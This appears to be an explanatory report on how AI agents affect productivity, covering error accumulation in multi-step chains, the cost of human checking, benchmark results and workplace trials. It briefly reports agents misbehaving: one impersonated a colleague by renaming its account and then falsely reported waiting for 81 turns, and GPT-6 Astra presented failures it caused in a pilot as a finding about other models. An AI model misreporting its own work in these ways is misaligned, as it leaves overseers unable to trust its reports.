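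This is one explanation for why steam engines, electricity and computers brought modest gains until firms reorganised production around them. Peyman Shahidi, one of the paper's authors, told Burnham that "up until reaching that threshold, the costs of adopting AI dominate the gains". The model does not include such a loss, because in it a firm can always keep working by hand. The loss would come from costs the model leaves out, such as software licences and training. Even if productivity does jump at individual firms, national figures might rise smoothly, because different jobs would reach their thresholds in different years.

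### Does AI use look like this?

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI could do, which steps people use it for, and what order the steps come in. They treated each of about 18,000 O\*NET tasks as one step and used human ratings from Eloundou and colleagues to identify the ones AI could do. Their data on use came from Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with the chatbot Claude to O\*NET tasks. O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so they asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks into a plausible sequence.

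The researchers also used a source in which people had recorded the order of steps. The American Productivity & Quality Center publishes practitioners' descriptions of business processes such as procurement and order management, covering 13,482 steps in 525 processes. The descriptions contain no information on AI, so they gave each step the labels of the most similar O\*NET task. This matching lost a lot of information, and only 4% of the steps were marked as done with AI, compared with 13% in O\*NET.

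In both sources, steps done with AI were next to each other more often than in a thousand random reshufflings. The runs of consecutive AI steps were short, though, averaging 1.45 steps in O\*NET and 1.16 in the documented processes, so most were a single step.

The researchers then compared similar activities in different occupations. People were 11 percentage points more likely to use AI for a step if they also used it for the step just before or just after. The gap fell to between 4 and 6 points when the comparison stayed within an occupational group or type of activity, and AI use two steps away no longer mattered.

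The results on scattering were mixed. Among the documented processes, AI did fewer of the steps when the exposed steps were further apart, even when the share of exposed steps was the same. An increase of one standard deviation in scattering was associated with a decrease of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in AI use. Across O\*NET occupations, the researchers found no clear effect. They think this may be because a language model guessed the order of the steps in that data. That is plausible, but the theory could also be wrong.

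The evidence is consistent with the model, but also with other explanations. The researchers counted a step as done with AI whether or not a person checked the result, so the data can't show whether two neighbouring steps formed a chain. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with two similar steps in a row and checks each result would produce the same pattern. The version of the index they cite also dates from early 2025, before most agent products appeared.

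### How errors pile up

Because errors accumulate, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without error only 60% of the time. The chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 14 steps with 95% reliability per step, at 69 steps with 99%, and at 693 steps with 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth thus allows a run about ten times as long with the same chance of success, so small gains in reliability can matter a lot for agents.

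This arithmetic assumes that each step carries the same risk, that failures are independent, and that an agent never repairs a mistake. Agents do repair some mistakes, for example by reading an error message and rewriting a query. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together. The first error typically came less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents recover.

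In one run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code, using a company's chat program. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A retry would not have changed the account's name back. Wang and colleagues judged that resetting the agent to the point before its error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the agent's plan or instructions were at fault, so it would have made the same error again after a reset. Retries can therefore cost much more than Demirer and colleagues assume.

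Researchers disagree on whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant as a run goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that agents fail at a roughly constant rate per minute of the time a person would need for the task. If that rate were the same for all tasks, the tasks that agents complete 80% of the time would be about three times shorter than those they complete half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues found them to be four to six times shorter. Ord concluded in 2026 that the risk declines as a task goes on.

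Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of success against task length cannot show whether the risk of failure rises during a run, because differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length can hide the rise. Zhao then gave two open models the same problems at two lengths. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. Multiplying success rates measured on separate steps would then overstate how often a chain succeeds.

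Retries and votes can reduce errors if the errors are random. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a puzzle into single moves and had a model answer each one several times until one answer led by a set number of votes. The number of votes needed grew only slowly with the length of the task, so the total cost rose little faster than the number of steps. But *LEAD* (2026) found that in another puzzle the errors were concentrated in a few hard steps, where a model consistently gave wrong answers more than half the time. More votes don't help with such steps. The middle step in the three-step example would fit poorly in a chain if its 30% success rate meant that AI always succeeds with some customers' records and never with others.

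The check may also miss errors. In the clerk's report, 26% of the agent's attempts at the six-step chain contain an error. If the clerk catches 90% of the faulty attempts, about 3.5% of the summaries the clerk accepts are wrong, only slightly more than the 3.1% if the clerk checked every step equally well. If errors in the middle of the chain are harder to see and the clerk catches only 60% of the faulty attempts, one in eight accepted summaries is wrong.

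### Checking as the scarce input

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that people's capacity to check will limit what agents add to the economy. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of work.) They compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of verifying it. The first falls as computing and data accumulate. They express the second as:

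cost of checking = the checker's pay × the time until an error shows ÷ the checker's experience

Checking work can take milliseconds, as when code fails to compile, or years, as when an investor may have to wait to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. By one account, a firm can safely give a task to agents only if AI does it for less than a worker's wage and checking the work costs less than the firm is willing to spend. In this account, only the share of tasks that meet both conditions, called the verifiable share, adds to useful output. This would explain why people first took up AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a user can judge in seconds.

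People who can check agents' work may become scarcer. Junior staff learn to recognise a bad ledger entry by making hundreds of entries, so a firm that gives this work to agents trains fewer people who could check it later. Experts' corrections also become training data for the next model. Catalini and colleagues worry most about tasks that agents do cheaply and people can't afford to check, because firms may hand them over anyway. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to use AI and how carefully to check it. A small change in ability can push that worker from careful checking to none at all, which suggests the shift to unchecked work could be sudden.

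Several things could make checking cheaper. A record of which documents an agent used lets the clerk go straight to the doubtful ones. Simulated cases could give juniors the practice they no longer get on the job, and legal liability or insurance would give firms a reason to pay for checks. Firms can also check a sample. If 15 of 300 reconciled statements are wrong and the clerk inspects 30, the sample will probably include one or two of the errors, but about one time in five it will include none. Sampling helps estimate the error rate but leaves most errors in the books, so it suits mistakes that are cheap to fix later.

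Catalini and colleagues distrust the most obvious remedy, having AI check AI, because similar models tend to miss the same errors. *LEAD* found that the hard steps often differ between models, so a checker built on a different model should catch more errors.

Part of the scarcity of checking comes from how Catalini and colleagues define it. They count any check that software can perform, such as a test of whether code runs, as ordinary work for machines, and only the rest as human checking. They have no data on how large the rest is. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) names mathematical proofs and formally verified code as work that a client can accept without trusting whoever did it, because a program can check it. A firm can also make its own work easier to check. If the wholesaler required a delivery note for every ledger entry, a simple script would catch the bogus £1,540 adjustment.

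### What agents change in the growth formula

Agents can raise the first term in Acemoglu's formula, the share of the economy in exposed tasks, because they can fetch records and operate other software, which many tasks in Eloundou and colleagues' E2 category require. A chain of steps done by AI can also include steps that raters would call unexposed. But exposure scores overstate how much work is worth giving to AI when the exposed steps are scattered among others, and the formula has no term for the order of steps. The four steps in the earlier example have the same exposure in either order, yet AI saves 13% of the time in one order and nothing in the other.

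The saving per task also grows when a person checks less often. For the clerk's report, it rises from 47% with an assistant to 63% with the six-step chain. If every exposed task followed this pattern, the estimated gain in total factor productivity would rise by about a third. The same chain at 85% reliability would add very little.

An augmented step still takes a person's time, so output stays tied to working hours. Automating the step ties output to computing instead, and the firm can buy more of that. The cost of the computing has to be subtracted from the saving, which Acemoglu's 27% figure does not do. Some of the extra output per hour would also count as capital deepening.

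Agents could raise or lower the cost of adoption, and so change the share of exposed tasks worth automating. An agent that connects to existing software through a common standard may need less of the customization for each workplace that Svanberg and colleagues found so costly in computer vision. But the firm has to decide what the agent may change, keep records of its actions and pay for whatever it breaks. It may also have to reorganize jobs. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor who wipes the board because calling in someone with a lower salary would interrupt the lecture. AI changes this tradeoff between wages and interruptions by taking over some steps and making it easier to pass work on, and in their model jobs can become either broader or narrower.

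## How much of a whole piece of work can agents complete?

The time an agent saves depends on how often it gets a whole job right. Since early 2025, several organisations have measured this by giving agents complete pieces of work, such as repairing a program or designing a ring, and comparing the results with professionals' work. The best scores in 2026 range from 3% to over 80%, largely because the tests differ in how fully they specify the task, who grades the work and what counts as a pass.

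### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues. The measure is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. The researchers collect over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark.
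2. They pay skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and average the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks they use estimates.
3. An agent attempts each task six times.
4. They fit a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time the task takes a person, and find where it crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic, which means that

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b × log₂(H ÷ t)

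where p is the chance of success, t the time the task takes a person, H the 50% time horizon and b a number that sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%.

For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR found a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. Those two points make b about 0.56. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 27% chance of completing an eight-hour one. It reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person about half a minute. That last figure extrapolates far beyond the data, and METR does not publish 99% lengths because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. Still, a two-hour horizon does not mean that a firm that needs near-certainty can hand over tasks anywhere near two hours long.

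A 50% success rate is an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from task to task. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed group. A firm that learns which tasks the agent always gets right can use it for those with much more confidence than the average suggests.

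METR's professionals also started each task without knowing the project. An eight-hour task in its collection takes a new hire or a freelancer eight hours, and someone who already knew the project would finish sooner.

In March 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. METR revised its test in January 2026, but the new version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, still had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises against taking that number literally, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they take people. In May METR labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

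METR published a new version with longer tasks on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent, since going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes between five and six doublings, or about 20 months at that pace.

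### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built the Remote Labor Index from projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index has 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. They include architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good.

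When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects (six). In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 15.8% (38 projects) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5. These results predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

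Some of the increase comes from a better set-up. Agents in the July round had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved the results.

One client wanted a 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude, and the Center for AI Safety judged the work unprofessional. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed and had no textures.

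### GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. Professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and financial analysis, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. They had an average of 14 years' experience. OpenAI made 220 of the tasks public. The tasks took experienced professionals about seven hours each on average. Other members of the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which.

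In the first results, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

The testing company Artificial Analysis now also uses the public tasks to rank models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares models' work in pairs, and the scores are scaled so that one Chinese model has 1,600 points. The ranking shows which models are better, but not how often any of them matches a professional.

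### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI tests agents on the work of its own staff. In February 2026 one of its researchers tried to hand over some of his tasks, and the agents failed all of them, as he described in *How close is AI to taking my job*. By October the test had grown to six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

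Epoch's graders check each result against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

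*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which Epoch published on 17 November, reports a further round of tests. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of conventional benchmarks. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a problem for firms that hope to have an agent check its own results.

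### Why the tests disagree

| Test | Tasks | Who judges | What counts as success | First result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | Software tasks, over 100 before the November update | Mostly a program | Solving the task half the time | About 50 minutes (March 2025) | About a working week (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Human evaluators | At least as good as the paid work | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
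| GDPval | 1,320, of which 220 are public | Professionals, blind | At least as good as a professional's work | 47.6% (September 2025) | 83.0% (March 2026) |
| Epoch AI's work | 11 in October 2026 | People, by hand | Every requirement for an employee | No task passed (February 2026) | No task passed; best average 82% (November 2026) |

METR's figure in the table is for tasks with a clear goal and an automatic check, the kind that reinforcement learning suits best. METR's November update added some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch saw the same pattern on a smaller scale, with models doing better at coding and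 data analysis than at work such as matching Epoch's house style from examples.

Automatic grading tends to overrate agents. METR found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. Its grading of newer models was still far too lenient. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. To spot the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at it, and agents are weak at operating such software.

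An agent can also have a high average score when almost none of its work is ready to use. AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks from office projects lasting several weeks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria of any model, but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. In an office, a report with one wrong figure goes back to its author, so the 3% is closer to the share of work that a manager could pass on unread. The average is more useful for judging how much is left for a person to fix.

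The results of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are harder to reconcile, because both compare the agent with a paid professional. In the first half of 2026 GPT-5.4 matched or beat the professional in 83% of GDPval comparisons, while the best published result on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects was about 4%. The kind of work probably accounts for the gap. GDPval mostly calls for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which models write well, while many of the freelance projects call for 3D models, animation or sound made in specialised software. Project length doesn't explain the gap, since the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people more time.

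GDPval also gives the agent the files it needs. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a task from another test, APEX-Agents, in which an agent must decide whether leaked data counts as personal under EU law. The folder holds the relevant documents alongside files from an unrelated client. In AA-Briefcase, the information is scattered across thousands of chat messages, emails and meeting transcripts. Finding the wholesaler's missing invoice in the mailbox of a colleague on leave is a problem of this kind, but a GDPval-style version of the task would have attached the invoice.

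Finally, the people who build a test choose how hard it is. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, deliberately takes its 206 tasks from fields where the strongest models are worth their price, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first at 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second at 16.4%. Safety filters lower both scores by blocking some biology and cybersecurity tasks.

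### What agents can do reliably

The strongest evidence is for software. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks agents complete 50% of the time are four to six times as long as those they complete 80% of the time. If that gap still holds, an agent with a 50% horizon of one working week would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about seven to ten hours. Agents can therefore finish many well-specified software tasks that take a skilled person a day, and some that take much longer. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best model in June 2026 solved 56% of MirrorCode, Epoch's set of very long coding tasks, and one run lasted 19 days without human intervention.

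Agents still struggle with long projects that require a lot of judgement. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

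Outside programming, agents reliably complete smaller pieces of work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Agents also operate ordinary software fairly well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks, taking about 40 minutes per task.

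### What a completed task costs

GDPval is the best place to compare costs, because OpenAI recorded them for both sides. Doing a task cost $361 of a professional's time on average, and reviewing an AI's attempt cost $86. GPT-5 took under five minutes and cost less than a dollar, so it looked several hundred times cheaper. But graders rated its work as good as the professional's only about 39% of the time. Someone has to review every attempt, and do the job again when it falls short:

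cost with AI = AI's attempt + review + (1 − success rate) × cost of doing the job by hand

| How the task gets done | Cost | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| Professional alone | $361 | 404 minutes |
| GPT-5 alone, with no review | under $1 | under 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 tries once; a professional reviews and redoes the failures | $307 | 360 minutes |
| The same, with 83% success | $148 | 182 minutes |

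The last row applies GPT-5.4's success rate to GPT-5's other costs, so it is only a rough guide. On those assumptions, raising the success rate from 39% to 83% halves the cost. At 100% the task would still cost $87, nearly all of it for the review. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure.

The cost comparison is worse for agents on the freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models. At the cap, running Fable 5 on all 240 projects would cost $36,000 and yield 38 acceptable results, or about $950 each, compared with an average of $600 for the freelancer. Opus 4.8 would cost $600 per acceptable result, not including the cost of checking the work. Both figures are upper limits, since most projects finished below the cap. A client who knew in advance which projects suited the agent would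 pay far less.

The formula also implies that trying an agent first saves money only if its success rate is higher than the combined cost of an attempt and its review, as a share of the cost of doing the job by hand. For GDPval, this threshold is about 24%. For Fable 5 on the freelance projects, it is 25% at the cap, excluding review, and the model succeeded on 16%.

Attempts can be expensive, and the 19-day MirrorCode run cost $2,600. Failures also add to the time per completed task. GPT-6 Astra takes 40 minutes per computer task and succeeds 72.6% of the time, which works out to 55 minutes per completed task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and succeeded 65.7% of the time, which works out to 114 minutes.

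### How much of the economy is within reach

All of these tests cover work that people do at a computer. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, estimate that office and knowledge work makes up 61% of US employment and that white-collar workers earn 74% of US pay. The office share of employment is 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. Multiplying the white-collar share of US pay by the Remote Labor Index's 15.8% gives 12% of all US pay, and multiplying it by GDPval's 83% gives 62%.

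Neither figure is a sound estimate, because neither set of tasks is a representative sample of office work, and the gap between them shows how little can be concluded from the tests alone. For comparison, Acemoglu counted tasks that make up 20% of GDP as exposed to AI, and tasks that make up 4.6% as worth automating. A success rate also differs from the share of tasks that can be automated. A firm that can't tell which 83% of results are good has to review all of them, while a firm that can tell may safely automate a smaller set of tasks and leave the rest to people. An agent that only half finishes a task can still save some time, though the tests count the task as a failure.

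The tests leave out much of what people do in office jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Anthropic's latest model close to expert level at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that this excludes the physical world, dealing with other people and most jobs, in which computer work is one task among many. A nurse, for example, has to turn patients as well as write the kind of care plan that GDPval grades.

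Gupta and Kumar (2026) try to allow for this in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, which scores 236 occupations. They reduce a task's score by 25% if it depends on personal contact, 30% if it carries legal responsibility and 40% if someone has to be physically present. The percentages are assumptions, and a list of keywords determines which tasks they apply to. The list includes "negotiate", but, as Gupta and Kumar acknowledge, it misses a task in which a sales representative consults clients to resolve problems after a contract. Only one of that occupation's 15 tasks has its score reduced. Judges rank among the most exposed occupations, even though a ruling has force only because a judge made it.

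Responsibility for errors limits the use of agents even where their work is good. If an agent posts a false entry in the wholesaler's ledger, the firm has to answer for it to its supplier and its auditor, so it will want someone to approve the entries. None of the four main tests measures whether a person would be willing to approve them.

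## How much time and money do agents save in real workplaces?

Tests such as GDPval show whether an agent can finish a job. How much time it saves at work also depends on how long people take to explain the job, check the result and deal with failures. Some researchers have timed each job, while others have counted the jobs that people do in an hour or a week. If working hours stay the same, one measure converts into the other:

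time saved per job = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + increase in jobs done per hour)

Someone who completes 25% more jobs an hour therefore spends 20% less time on each.

### Trials of assistants

The experiments behind the early growth estimates all involved assistants. Time savings were largest on short laboratory tasks, at 40% for Noy and Zhang's writers and 56% for Peng's programmers. Gains in ordinary work were smaller. Customer service workers resolved 14% more issues per hour, which means they spent 12% less time on each. Cui and colleagues pooled trials of 4,867 programmers at three companies, in which a randomly selected group got a tool that suggests code. Programmers with the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, which means they spent 21% less time on each. The laboratory tasks suited the tools well, whereas people in the field also had to do work that did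 not.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested whether newer models help more. Merali randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 language models or none on professional tasks of about 25 minutes each. They earned $15 for an acceptable result and another $15 for a good one. Base earnings rose from $0.69 a minute without AI to $1.24 with it, which corresponds to about 45% less time per task. Each year of model progress cut the time by another 8%. Using a model trained with ten times as much computing cut it by about 6%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

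The strongest models earned average grades above 6 out of 7 on their own, but people who used them scored about 4.3, no higher than people who used weak models. Merali concluded that people had made the strong models' drafts worse.

AI also helped much less with tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. It raised base earnings by $0.83 a minute on analysis and writing but by only $0.18 on these multi-step tasks, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The participants had text-only chatbots, so they had to carry out the steps themselves, including some that an agent could have done.

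### Merged changes

Most of the evidence on agents comes from programming, because programmers record their work in units that others can count. They save small sets of changes, called commits, and group them into pull requests, which are proposals that other programmers review before adding the changes to the project.

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor made the agent the default, according to Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, which Cursor published. If hours worked stayed the same, each merged pull request took 28% less time on average.

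This count leaves out the time reviewers spend on pull requests they reject. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that the chance of a project merging an agent's pull request was 64% at the stage of development where it was lowest. At that rate, reviewers look at about 11 pull requests for every 7 they accept. The count also treats a one-line fix and a new feature as equal, and it does not measure hours worked.

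### METR's trials with experienced programmers

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers to measure directly how AI affected the time they spent on tasks. The programmers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, yet the programmers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%. Willison, who noted this estimate when the results came out, suspected that people need more practice with these tools than they expect.

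An error of nearly 40 points is a good reason to distrust surveys of self-reported gains. BMO Economics' *Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* (2026) cites an Atlanta Fed survey of nearly 750 executives in which perceived gains also exceeded measured ones. That gap may exist because the extra revenue had not yet arrived.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The programmers submitted over 800 tasks, and many were by then using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

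METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because people who rely on agents no longer want to work without them. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, and leaving out such a task removes a 90% saving from the average. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave programmers less reason to accept the study's rules. Programmers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

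### A customer service agent at Alibaba

Outside software, the most detailed evidence comes from a trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026). Alibaba ran the trial in August 2024, with weaker models than firms have now. It randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise an agent, while 345 others worked as before. The agent handled only standard requests, which made up 5.8% of the 680,676 chats, and the worker took over when it ran into difficulty.

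Standard chats were 16.8% shorter for workers with the agent, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem within a week. But customers rated these chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The remaining chats, which workers still handled themselves, were 1.8% shorter and received slightly better ratings, probably because workers could give them more attention. Across all chats, the time saving was 3.2%.

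Wang and colleagues also matched the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled alone:

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 lower |
| The worker decided to step in | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 lower |
| Software flagged a problem that the agent could not solve | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change |
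| Software flagged an upset customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 lower |

Nearly two-thirds of the agent's chats therefore took longer than they would have without it. Out of 100 chats of equal length, the successes would save the time of about 23 chats and the failures would add the time of about 13. The net saving of 10% is lower than the 16.8% from the main comparison, which used a different method. Both figures depend on a minority of chats that went very well.

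The shorter chats did not automatically save Alibaba money. It paid workers for each standard chat, whether the agent or the worker resolved it.

### What AI companies report about themselves

The largest figures come from the companies that make the agents. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. These figures partly measure the same change. If engineers still wrote as much code by hand as in 2024, a 45-fold increase would mean that Claude wrote about 98% of the code.

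OpenAI's figures count tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and paid contractors, found that the median researcher at the company generated over 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many.

These numbers show that people at the two companies have changed how they work, but not how much more the companies get done, since there is no comparison group and the companies sell the tools. OpenAI's staff also have unlimited access to the models and know them unusually well, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge. The figures also count text, but an agent that fails four times before it succeeds writes more tokens than one that succeeds at once, and a programmer who replaces 500 lines of code with 50 has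 often improved the program.

Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would have bothered to do before. METR (2026) cites an internal Anthropic survey in which such work made up 27% of the work done with Claude. METR found something similar in 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff ran in January 2026. It used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same results, then divided this by the time the staff had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, and the person with the highest ratio typically had more than two agents running at once.

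METR treats those ratios as soft upper bounds. It examined one employee's pull requests more closely and found that about 47% of the estimated hours were for work the employee would not have done without AI. Staff also gave lower estimates of their own savings than the model did.

Epoch AI applied the same method to 7,524 merged changes in Codex's public code. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours unaided. Nobody could do that much in a day without AI, but the finding depends on the same kind of estimate.

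### From code to finished software

Code is useful only once it becomes a program that people can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the extra code written with AI tools to that stage, for more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. It compares each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for tools that suggest code as the programmer types and for agents that work alongside the programmer. A release is a numbered version of a program published for others to use.

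| Weekly output per programmer | Code suggestions | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Agents thus brought over eight times as much code but only 20% more releases. The researchers explain this with a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How well one can make up for a shortage of the other is called the elasticity of substitution. They estimate it at 0.25, and any value below one means that the scarcer input holds back the whole. In the standard formula, this gives:

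output of a stage = (0.75 × input from the previous stage⁻³ + 0.25 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays at its level before AI while the amount of code grows without limit, the output of the next stage rises by at most 59%. After five such stages, releases rise by less than 10%. By this formula, 45 times as much code as before AI would add hardly any more releases than eight times as much. The 20% rise in releases with agents exceeds that limit, probably because agents also do some of the later work, such as preparing pull requests. The researchers call the model highly stylised, and they fitted it to the code-suggestion tools of 2022.

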